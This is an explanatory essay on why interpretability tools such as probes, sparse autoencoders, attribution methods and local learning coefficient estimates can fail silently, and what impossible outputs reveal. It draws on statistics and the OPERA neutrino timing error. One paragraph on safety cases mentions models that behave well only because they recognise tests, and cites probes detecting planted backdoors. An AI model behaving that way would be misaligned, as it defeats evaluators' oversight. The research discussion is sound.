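# Impossible Outputs as Evidence That an Interpretability Tool Has Failed

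## What interpretability tools measure and what they assume

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work is measurement. A tool takes the network's internal numbers and computes one or more new numbers from them, such as how complex the network is, how much each word of a prompt mattered, or how well a classifier can identify a topic from one layer. Researchers interpret these results correctly only if certain assumptions hold. Sometimes a tool returns an impossible output, a value that those assumptions rule out, such as a negative value for a quantity that can only be positive. An impossible output is evidence that the measurement failed. A failed measurement can also produce an ordinary number, which is harder to deal with.

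A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The weights, also called parameters, are stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular input. To train a network, developers define a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, and a program adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability tools are meant to find out what it has learned.

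### Tools as measuring instruments

Statisticians distinguish the quantity they want to know, the estimand, from the procedure that computes a value for it from finite data, the estimator. The computed value can easily differ from the estimand. For a bathroom scale, the estimand is a person's weight, and the estimator is a sensor under the plate plus a conversion into kilograms. The conversion assumes a firm, level floor. On an uneven floor, the scale still displays a number in kilograms, but the number may be wrong. The owner can tell that a reading of −3 kg is wrong, but can't tell from the reading alone that 68 kg is wrong when the true weight is 72 kg.

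*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this vocabulary to interpretability by treating every method as an estimator. A method takes a finite record of a network's activations and outputs, sometimes collected while researchers intervene on the network, and returns an estimated explanation. We can therefore ask what any tool's estimand is and what must be true for the estimate to be close to it.

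### Five families of tools

Complexity estimates measure how intricate a trained model's solution is as a single number. The local learning coefficient (LLC), for example, expresses how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. A lower value means that more of the neighbouring settings perform about as well as the trained weights. The definition that Barez and colleagues give requires the trained weights to be at a local minimum, where no nearby setting has a lower loss. But training runs stop when the schedule or the budget runs out, not necessarily at a minimum.

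Feature attribution methods give each piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its share in the output. Simple saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image, and divide the difference in output among the pixels. They assume that the baseline represents the absence of information. An all-black baseline violates this assumption for a model that reads X-rays, because dark regions of an X-ray carry information.

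A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's fitted weights, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy. Treating that accuracy as a fact about the network assumes that the probe succeeds because of information in $h$, not because of its own capacity to learn. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations hold no information about the property.

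Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the observation that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, out of a large dictionary: $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, with most of the strengths $z_i$ equal to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

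where the first term measures how bad the reconstruction is, the second grows as the strengths grow, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The tool returns the dictionary and, for each input, the list of active features, which people or other models then label by looking at the text that sets each feature off. Treating those labels as the network's own concepts assumes that the dictionary is the one the network uses and not just one of many that reconstruct the activations equally well. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on unstated assumptions in the field, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues that put pressure on this assumption: about a third of the features in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data. Changing nothing but the random seed is enough to cause trouble. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the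 features stay the same, although common and semantically clear ones tend to be steadier.

Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a network's components that carries out some behaviour. Its basic operation is activation patching: replacing a component's activation with its value on another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher also runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum and stores the activations. Then comes a third run, on the Eiffel Tower sentence again, in which one component's activation is overwritten with the stored Colosseum value while everything downstream computes as usual. If $M$ is a score for the behaviour, here the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", the effect of the component is

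$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

A large $s$ suggests that the component carries information about which city it is. Researchers repeat the measurement over many components, or over the connections between them, keep the ones with large effects as the circuit, and score the circuit by how much of the behaviour it reproduces on its own. One assumption, which Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity, is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant route. They describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching along the supposedly correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change.

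Papers seldom state such assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Two other coders also found no such section in a set of thirty papers, but this is weaker evidence because they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu chose their ten papers by hand, so the audit can't be used to estimate a rate for the field, though the ten include pioneering papers on SAEs and automated circuit discovery.

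### Four ways a measurement goes wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper cites comparable results for interpretability tools run on networks with random weights, and sorts the underlying failures into four modes.

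The salmon result is an example of estimation error. The data are finite, and a different sample, random seed or setting would have given a different answer. The usual statistical remedies are more data, error bars and corrections for multiple tests.

Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits the network well. The paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified stand-in for the network and scores it by its average error over a range of questions $q$ about the network,

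$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. If even the best $e$ has a large $L$, the tool is searching among the wrong kind of explanation. A search for straight-line directions would run into this if the network stored the concept on a curve.

Under non-identifiability, by contrast, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, a network receives an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Its output therefore always equals $X$. Setting $B$ to 0 tests the circuit consisting of $A$ alone. The output is still $X$, so that circuit gets a perfect score, and so does the circuit consisting of $B$ alone. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, since the two are the same size and play interchangeable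 roles, and neither does collecting more data of the same sort. Different interventions can rule out both circuits. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the full network output 1 whatever the input, but the circuit with only $B$ still predicts $X$, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 eliminates the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving the circuit that contains both nodes. It is obvious which nodes to force in this toy network, but finding the interventions that separate rival explanations in a large network is an open problem.

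In the last mode, the tool measures one quantity correctly, but researchers use the result to make a claim about another. For example, they use a probe to show that a concept can be read from the activations, then conclude that the network uses the concept, even though later layers may never use that information.

One could object that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. The paper responds that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. That seems right for the first mode and much of the last. It is less reassuring for non-identifiability, because both wrong circuits in the toy example had perfect scores, so there was no bad score to correct.

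### Silent failures and safety cases

A silent failure is an invalid measurement whose value looks normal. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six failures from a research programme on how language models refuse requests and represent moral content. One involves a tool that measures the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a direction's length in activation space that lies inside a given subspace. Here the subspace had three dimensions and represented moral content. If the direction associated with refusal scored low, a researcher would naturally conclude that refusal has little to do with moral content.

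As a check, Reblitz-Richardson ran the tool on moral-content directions that should have scored high, holding out each in turn while the others defined the subspace. At the point in the prompt where the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct settles whether to refuse, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions with matching statistics reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile, so the known moral directions did not stand out from chance. Activations at that point vary in effectively only 14.7 dimensions, so a typical random direction already has about $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$ of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. A low score there therefore could not show that anything was absent. Every score was between 0 and 1, so checking for values outside the permitted range would not have caught the problem.

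In another of the six, a calculation that skipped a rescaling step overstated the contributions of single attention heads (components that move information between words) about threefold. All six come from one programme, and each rests on one or two models, so they show that silent failures happen but not how often. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns that assumptions that appear valid in controlled settings may silently fail once a system is in use.

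Failures of this kind matter most when other people rely on the number, as they might in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Interpretability results can be part of the evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence, meaning evidence that explains a model's behaviour, as a separate category alongside test results and expert judgement.

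Probes could be useful for assessing safety because a model may behave well in tests only because it recognises them as tests, and its outputs alone would not reveal this. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted backdoor, in which simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The same survey nonetheless lists evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. These positions are compatible because the researchers in the experiment knew which inputs triggered the backdoor and could check the probe against them. Someone certifying a new model has no such list, so if a probe detects nothing, the model could be safe or the probe could be failing to work on that model.

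The reader of a safety case is in an even worse position, because they see the number without the conditions under which it was measured. A safety case could state that "the refusal direction lies mostly outside the moral subspace" and have the arithmetic right, but a reader would have to know about the 14.7 dimensions to see that the statement supports no conclusion.

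## What makes an output impossible and what it proves

Suppose a tool estimates a quantity $\theta$, and its designers can prove that if their stated assumptions $A$ hold, $\theta$ lies in a set $R$ of permitted values. For example, $R$ is all numbers from zero upwards for a weight, and the interval from 0 to 1 for a share of a total. The tool's output is impossible if its estimate $\hat\theta$ lies outside $R$.

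The set $R$ has to follow from $A$. A bathroom scale that displays 400 kg is almost certainly wrong, but no assumption about the sensor or the floor excludes that reading, so it is only implausible. A reading of −3 kg is impossible because it contradicts the assumption that the scale is measuring a weight.

### Bounds, identities, scales and false positives

Four different situations can make a researcher say that a result "can't be right", and they don't all justify the same conclusion.

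A broken bound is a single number outside the range that a proof guarantees. For example, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can't be negative at a true local minimum, because the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings can't grow as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. A negative estimate there breaks the bound.

A broken identity is a set of numbers that fails to satisfy an equation it should satisfy. Additivity, for example, requires attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. If a credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.9 and the baseline applicant 0.2, the attributions must sum to 0.7. If a tool returns 0.4 for income, 0.2 for age and 0.3 for past defaults, the sum is 0.9 and something has gone wrong, even though each number is plausible on its own. Identities exclude far more outputs than bounds do, because almost any change to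 one number breaks the equation. They still miss errors that cancel, such as moving 0.1 from income to age. A check also needs a small tolerance for rounding, so that a sum of 0.6999998 doesn't count as a violation.

A score can fall outside its expected range without any error in the measurement or arithmetic if its formula doesn't limit it to that range. For example, the normalised faithfulness score divides a circuit's performance by the full model's, after subtracting a corrupted baseline from both. A circuit can outperform the full model, so a score above one can be valid, and it is a mistake to read the score as a percentage that can't exceed 100.

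Finally, a tool may report structure in a null model, a system known to lack it. In the best-known case, a brain scan analysis found active spots in a dead salmon. The same output would be unremarkable for a living brain, and researchers reject it only because they know the salmon was dead. One such finding does not by itself prove that the tool has failed, because a test with a false alarm rate of 5% will flag about one null model in twenty even when it works as designed. If the tool flags most null models, however, a positive result on a real network is only weak evidence of structure.

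An output is strictly impossible only if it violates a bound or an identity. Off-scale scores and false positives can be good reasons to distrust a tool, but neither contradicts the tool's assumptions by itself.

### From an impossible value to a failed premise

The argument from an impossible value to a failed measurement needs four premises:

1. The theory applies. The assumptions $A$ hold for this network, and therefore $\theta$ is in $R$.
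2. The code is right. The program computes the estimator that its documentation describes.
3. The estimator has converged. The procedure ran long enough, with suitable settings, for its results to centre on $\theta$.
4. The noise is small. Random error in this particular run is smaller than the gap between $\hat\theta$ and $R$.

If all four were true, $\hat\theta$ could not lie where it does. So at least one is false. In symbols, the impossible value establishes

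$$\neg(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3 \wedge P_4), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \neg P_1 \vee \neg P_2 \vee \neg P_3 \vee \neg P_4 .$$

An impossible output proves that at least one premise is false, but not which one, and more than one may be. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An observation tests a hypothesis only together with the auxiliary assumptions needed to derive a prediction from it. A researcher who sees a negative complexity and concludes that the network isn't at a local minimum has skipped three other explanations, as has one who blames the random seed.

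An impossible value also gives some information about the size of the error. Let $d$ be the distance from $\hat\theta$ to the nearest point of $R$. If the true value is in $R$, then

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \ge d .$$

A scale that displays −3 kg is off by at least 3 kg. But if the person standing on it weighs 70 kg, it is off by 73 kg, so an output just outside the possible range can still have a large error. Changing the −3 to 0 would remove the visible sign of the error but leave the reading 70 kg too low.

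Researchers have to vary the premises separately to find the one that failed. More data or more random seeds will reduce noise. A longer run or different settings can reveal a lack of convergence, and running the program on a small system with a known answer can expose a bug. If the impossible value persists through all of these checks, an error in the theory is the main remaining explanation. The search can take a long time even when everyone is sure something is wrong.

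### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam made 730 km away at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock. Their speed is the distance divided by the flight time, and under special relativity it cannot exceed the speed of light. In September 2011 CERN announced that more than 15,000 events appeared to show a speed about 20 parts per million above that limit. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, on a journey of about 2.4 milliseconds.

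Noise couldn't explain a gap that size, because the team put its timing uncertainty below 10 nanoseconds. The error had to be in relativity, the analysis or the equipment. Relativity had strong independent support. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, corrected version) notes that neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. The original announcement called a change to Einstein's theory unlikely for similar reasons, and quoted the experiment's spokesperson as saying that months of cross-checks had found no instrumental effect.

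The team then repeated the measurement. In the original runs, each burst of protons lasted 10.5 microseconds, and the analysts could match neutrinos to protons only statistically. For the repeat, CERN sent pulses 3 nanoseconds long, so each neutrino had a known departure time. About 20 clean events gave the same result. This ruled out the statistical matching, which had been a reasonable explanation, but the new run used the same clocks, so any error in them remained.

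The fault was a poor connection in an optical fibre, which carried a time signal 8.3 km from a GPS receiver on the surface down to the detector's master clock. The analysis corrected for the delay in the fibre, which the team had measured in 2006 and 2007 as about 40,996 nanoseconds, but when team members measured it again in December 2011, they got about 41,069. Because of the poor connection, at the clock end, less light reached the converter that turned the optical signal into an electrical one. The electrical signal therefore rose more slowly, and the clock registered each tick about 73 nanoseconds late. As a result, it recorded every neutrino as arriving too early, which made the neutrinos look faster than they were.

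The 73-nanosecond correction for the cable was larger than the 60 nanoseconds by which the neutrinos had seemed to arrive early. In *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, Giacomelli (2013) gives an insider's account of the meeting at which the Bologna group applied the correction and found that its neutrinos were now slower than light. A young colleague started a confused discussion by remarking, "let us hope that there is not a second error". The second error was in the master clock, whose oscillator ran 0.124 parts per million fast. This error grew from zero to as much as 74 nanoseconds within each 0.6-second cycle of data collection, which made flights look longer and hid part of the cable's effect. With both corrections in place, Adam and colleagues report that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and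 a systematic one of about 8. As far as OPERA could tell, they travelled at the speed of light.

The impossible value had two causes, which shifted it in opposite directions. The cable fault alone was more than large enough to explain the anomaly, and a less careful group might have looked no further.

Independent equipment did more than repetition to settle the matter. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, measured just seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam, all travelling at a speed consistent with that of light. Those seven were more informative about OPERA's timing than the 15,000 timed with OPERA's suspect clock. The team also used cosmic-ray particles that crossed OPERA and then a neighbouring detector, LVD, about 160 m away. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when a technician reconnected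 the fibre, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data from 2009 to 2011. A follow-up under the same title, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012), reports that neutrinos in a new run in May 2012, with improved timing, arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, with a systematic uncertainty of 3.0 nanoseconds.

Physicists could blame the equipment with some confidence because a century of evidence supported the bound. An assumption in interpretability such as "training has reached a local minimum" has no comparable record, and there is good reason to doubt it for many networks. When an interpretability tool returns an impossible value, it is therefore much more likely than in the physicists' case that the theory doesn't apply.

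### Noise and negative estimates

Treating an impossible value as proof that a tool has failed assumes that noise is small, so a user can easily dismiss a bad value by blaming noise. Sometimes the user is right. An estimator is unbiased if its results average out to the true value over many repetitions. If the true value is zero and the results vary, some must be negative even when the estimator is working correctly, because non-negative numbers that average zero are all zero. Negative results also occur when the true value is small and positive, if the noise is roughly symmetrical and large compared with that value.

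Suppose the true value is 0.5, and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard error of 1. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the average of all such estimates. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ for its density, the share of negative estimates is

$$\Pr(\hat\theta < 0) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31 .$$

Almost a third of the results break the bound, although all four premises except small noise are true. A researcher might be tempted to delete the negative results as failed runs. The average of the rest is

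$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta \mid \hat\theta > 0] = 0.5 + \frac{\varphi(0.5)}{\Phi(0.5)} \approx 1.01,$$

about twice the truth. Clipping, which replaces each negative result with zero, does less damage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\theta, 0)] = 0.5\,\Phi(0.5) + \varphi(0.5) \approx 0.70 .$$

The distortion matters most when there is nothing to find:

| Treatment of negative results | Average if the truth is 0.5 | Average if the truth is 0 |
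|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Clip them to zero | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Delete them | 1.01 | 0.80 |

With deletion, a quantity that is exactly zero gets an average of 0.80, and collecting more runs makes that wrong number look more precise.

Clipping can be sensible for someone who needs one best guess and will never average it with others. If the true value can't be negative, moving a single estimate from −0.8 to 0 always brings it closer to the truth. In the example with a true value of 0.5, clipping reduces the average squared error from 1 to about 0.59. The raw values are better for anyone who will combine results or wants to know whether the tool works.

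We compare the gap $d$ with the standard error to judge whether noise could explain an impossible value. Noise is most likely to produce such a value when the true value is right at the edge of $R$, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an estimate landing at least $d$ beyond the edge is at most $\Phi(-d/\text{SE})$. If the edge is at zero and the standard error is 1, an estimate of −0.4 is unremarkable because the limit is 34%, but an estimate of −5 has a limit of about 3 in 10 million, so noise is no longer a serious explanation. The number of measurements also matters. If someone measures a thousand quantities that are all truly zero, one or two estimates will probably fall more than three standard errors below zero.

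A biology paper about a small crustacean reports impossible values for heritability. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, so it should lie between 0 and 1. *Are Ponto-Caspian species able to cross salinity barriers?* gives ten estimates for growth and survival under different conditions, including −0.26 (±0.67) and 1.36 (±0.61). The paper attributes the values outside the range to random error, which is plausible for these two because their errors are large enough to reach the possible range. It also gives a value of 1.3 (±0.16) for survival. If the ± figures are standard errors, this value is nearly two standard errors above the limit. One such result among ten could still be chance, but it would justify rechecking the method more than the other two would.

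The neutrino result illustrates a weakness in this comparison. A standard error measures only the variation between repeated samples or runs. The loose cable shifted every measurement by the same amount, so it added nothing to the scatter. Similarly, a tool with a bad setting can return −5 on every seed with tiny error bars. Small error bars rule out noise as the cause, but they don't test the other three premises.

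### How statisticians dealt with the same question

Statisticians have argued for decades about estimates that fall outside their permitted range. Three of their cases closely resemble those in interpretability.

Factor analysis explains several observed scores by a hidden common factor plus a separate error for each score. The variance of each error is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Software regularly returns negative ones anyway, and statisticians call them Heywood cases. A small example shows that noise need not be involved. Three tests, in reading, spelling and arithmetic, each have a variance of 1. If a single factor accounts for all the correlation between them, with strengths $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$, then each correlation is the product of two strengths, and

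$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} .$$

Suppose reading correlates 0.8 with spelling and 0.7 with arithmetic, while spelling and arithmetic correlate 0.5. These correlations can occur together, but a one-factor model gives $\lambda_1^2 = 0.56/0.5 = 1.12$. The factor would have to account for 112% of the variance in reading, leaving an error variance of −0.12. If these are the exact population correlations, sampling noise can't explain the impossible variance, so the one-factor model is false. Perhaps reading and spelling share something that arithmetic lacks.

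With a real sample, the analyst doesn't know whether the negative variance comes from such a structural mistake or from chance. *Testing Negative Error Variances* (Kolenikov and Bollen, 2012) explains how a wrongly specified model produces Heywood cases in the population and describes several ways to test whether an observed case comes from such a model. These include confidence intervals and bootstrap resampling, which re-estimates the model on many random redraws of the data. If the interval around the negative variance reaches zero or above, chance could still explain it.

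Making the software keep the variance at zero or above moves the error to where it is harder to notice. Jorgensen, in the forum thread *Constraining all error variances to be positive*, warns that this biases the other estimates and the statistic that measures the model's fit. In the example of the three tests, setting the error variance of reading to zero fixes its strength at 1. If the other two strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, to match reading's correlations, the model implies that spelling and arithmetic correlate 0.56, when the true figure is 0.5. Adjusting the strengths to correct that figure would spoil the match with reading's correlations.

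Heritability raises a different issue, which is whether a negative value was ever impossible. Steinsaltz, Dahl and Wachter (2020), in *On Negative Heritability and Negative Estimates of Heritability*, start from the fact that the word has two meanings. One is the share of variance due to genes that add up independently, and a share of variance can't be negative. The other is a slope, which describes how strongly similarity in genes goes with similarity in the trait. The usual software fits something close to the slope. It models the covariance of the trait across people as proportional to

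$$\frac{h}{1-h}\,G + I,$$

where $h$ is the heritability, $G$ is a table of how genetically similar each pair of people is, and $I$ represents independent individual variation. For positive $h$, relatives resemble each other. For negative $h$, relatives differ more than strangers do, and the formula remains mathematically valid down to a limit somewhat below zero.

Relatives can differ more than strangers do. Steinsaltz and colleagues cite an example that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out around 1960, a form of jaundice in newborns that results when the mother's antibodies attack a substance in the fetus. A mother who had the condition as a baby doesn't make those antibodies, so her children don't get it. Steinsaltz and colleagues also build a general model in which relatives make each other less alike, as related trees might when they compete for the same sunlight. They prove that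 if this effect is strong enough, the estimate settles at a value below zero as the sample grows.

Collecting more data can help separate noise from a false assumption. Steinsaltz and colleagues compare the noisy case to estimating the weight of water droplets by adding them one at a time to a container on a poor scale. The estimated weight per drop may be negative after a few drops, but the chance of that falls toward zero as measurements accumulate. If an assumption is false, more data can instead make the negative estimate more certain. This test works well when data are easy to collect, as they are for many interpretability tools, because running the estimator again takes only computer time. But more data wouldn't remove a coding error either, so a persistent negative estimate doesn't prove that the theory is wrong.

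Twin studies offer a less clear example. They infer heritability from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. *Estimating the heritability of psychological measures in the Human Connectome Project dataset* describes two measures on which identical twins were less alike than fraternal twins, which implies an impossible negative heritability. Both measures gave consistent results when people took them twice, so unreliable tests probably don't explain this, though a small sample of twins might. The paper notes that most researchers attribute such results to noise, but that the results could instead be evidence against the assumptions behind the calculation.

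In the same field, Steinsaltz and colleagues estimated the heritability of the activity of 4,119 genes in 375 people, using genetic variants near each gene. Many estimates were negative, and the average across all genes was 6.2%. Deleting the negative estimates raised the average to 9.0%, and clipping them to zero raised it to 6.6%. As in the bell-curve calculation, deletion raised the average much more than clipping did.

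Negative estimates can be useful. *Population-specificity of human DNA methylation*, a study of chemical marks on DNA, kept its negative heritabilities, which it attributed to limited data. It compared the whole distribution of estimates with 1,000 randomised versions. The excess of positive values in the real data suggested about 762 heritable sites in one population sample and 930 in another, although the method couldn't identify which sites they were. Discarding the negative estimates would have removed half of the evidence of how wide the noise was.

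The deviance information criterion, a score for comparing statistical models, contains a complexity measure that can go negative, which makes it the nearest precedent for a negative LLC. Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, wanted to count the parameters of models in which the number isn't clearly defined, because some parameters constrain others. A Bayesian analysis returns a whole distribution of plausible parameter values, called the posterior. The deviance $D(\theta) = -2\log L(\text{data}\mid\theta)$ measures how badly a given parameter value fits the data. The effective number of parameters is

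$$p_D = \mathbb{E}[D(\theta)] - D(\mathbb{E}[\theta]),$$

the average misfit over the posterior minus the misfit at the posterior's average. A model with more freedom has plausible values scattered in more directions around the best fit, so its average misfit exceeds the misfit at the centre by more.

If $D$ is bowl-shaped, $p_D$ can't be negative, because the average height of points on a bowl is never below the height at their average position (Jensen's inequality). But suppose the posterior has two peaks, at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, with equal weight and a deviance of 10 at each. The average parameter value is 0, which lies between the peaks and fits badly, with a deviance of, say, 30. Then $p_D = 10 - 30 = -20$, which is impossible for a number of parameters. The presentation *DIC slides* (2006) notes that the justification for $p_D$ generally depends on the posterior approaching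 a normal distribution, which has a single peak, as data accumulate.

A negative $p_D$ is unusually informative. If the code is right and the averages are accurate, it proves that the deviance isn't convex over the region the posterior covers, so the analyst knows where to look. A Heywood case is much less informative, because many different structural mistakes can produce the same negative variance.

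### Values inside the range

The premises together imply that the output will lie in $R$, so a value outside $R$ proves that at least one premise is false. A value in $R$ doesn't confirm the premises, because many false premises also lead to outputs in $R$.

OPERA's half-corrected result shows that a measurement can satisfy a physical bound and still be wrong. After the cable correction, but before anyone had found the oscillator fault, the neutrinos appeared to be slower than light. Relativity allows that for any particle with mass, so someone who had checked only the bound would have accepted the result. The physicists were suspicious only because they also knew how close to the speed of light the neutrinos should be. Adam and colleagues calculate that a neutrino at OPERA's energies should fall short of it by less than one part in $10^{19}$. The half-corrected neutrinos were late by about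 13 nanoseconds in 2.4 milliseconds, or roughly five parts in a million.

If the correlation between spelling and arithmetic in the three school tests were 0.6 instead of 0.5, $\lambda_1^2$ would be $0.56/0.6 \approx 0.93$ and the error variance would be 0.07, which is a possible value. But three strengths can reproduce these three correlations exactly whether or not a common factor exists, so the one-factor model could be as false as before, and no calculation from these correlations would reveal it.

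A permitted value is more reassuring if an invalid measurement would often have produced an impossible one. Counterintuitively, worse models can produce fewer impossible values. In *Improper Solutions in Structural Equation Models*, Chen, Bollen and colleagues (2001) used simulated data, for which they knew the correct model, and fitted models that left out some of the true connections between hidden factors and observed scores. The more connections a model left out, the fewer improper solutions (error variances estimated at zero or below) appeared.

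## Negative estimates of model complexity

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained network can't be negative, but the programs that estimate it sometimes return negative numbers. In small cases, the mathematics is simple enough to work out when a measurement fault produces a negative number and when it produces an ordinary positive one.

### Complexity as shrinking volume

The number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's complexity because many weight settings can produce the same network. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by one weight and its output by another, doubling one and halving the other often leaves the network's output unchanged. The LLC measures how much freedom there is to change the weights in this way near their trained values. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with such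 redundancies.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$. They consider the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and write $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of that region. As $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

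where $c$ is a positive constant, $m$ is a positive whole number and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. In the simplest case $m = 1$, and the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$.

Their two examples each have two weights. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within tolerance form a disc of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, it is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area $8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates for small $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 10,000 but the cross by only about 10. The LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

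Since the volume can't grow as the tolerance shrinks, the LLC is never negative. It is zero only if the loss is exactly constant around $w^*$, which can happen when some of a network's units switch off completely. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes such a point in a tiny network.

The complexity of a network with $d$ parameters also can't exceed $d/2$. A smooth loss has zero slope at a minimum, so near $w^*$ it rises no faster than some constant $C$ times the squared distance from $w^*$. Every setting within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon/C}$ of $w^*$ is therefore within tolerance. These settings form a $d$-dimensional ball with volume proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. The low-loss region contains this ball, so its volume can't shrink faster than $\epsilon^{d/2}$.

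### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

It isn't feasible to measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The usual program instead samples weight settings around $w^*$ and records how much worse they perform on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over settings drawn with probability proportional to

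$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The first term favours settings with low loss. The second favours settings close to $w^*$, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly.

This average recovers the volume exponent. If the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the amount of volume with excess loss close to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Ignoring the $\gamma$ term, the sampler weights that volume by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$, so the average excess loss is

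$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \epsilon\cdot\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}\,d\epsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. The choice $\beta = 1/\log n$ comes from a theorem of Watanabe's, which says that the estimate is then right on average as the amount of data grows without limit. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often use other values because the sampler behaves better with them.

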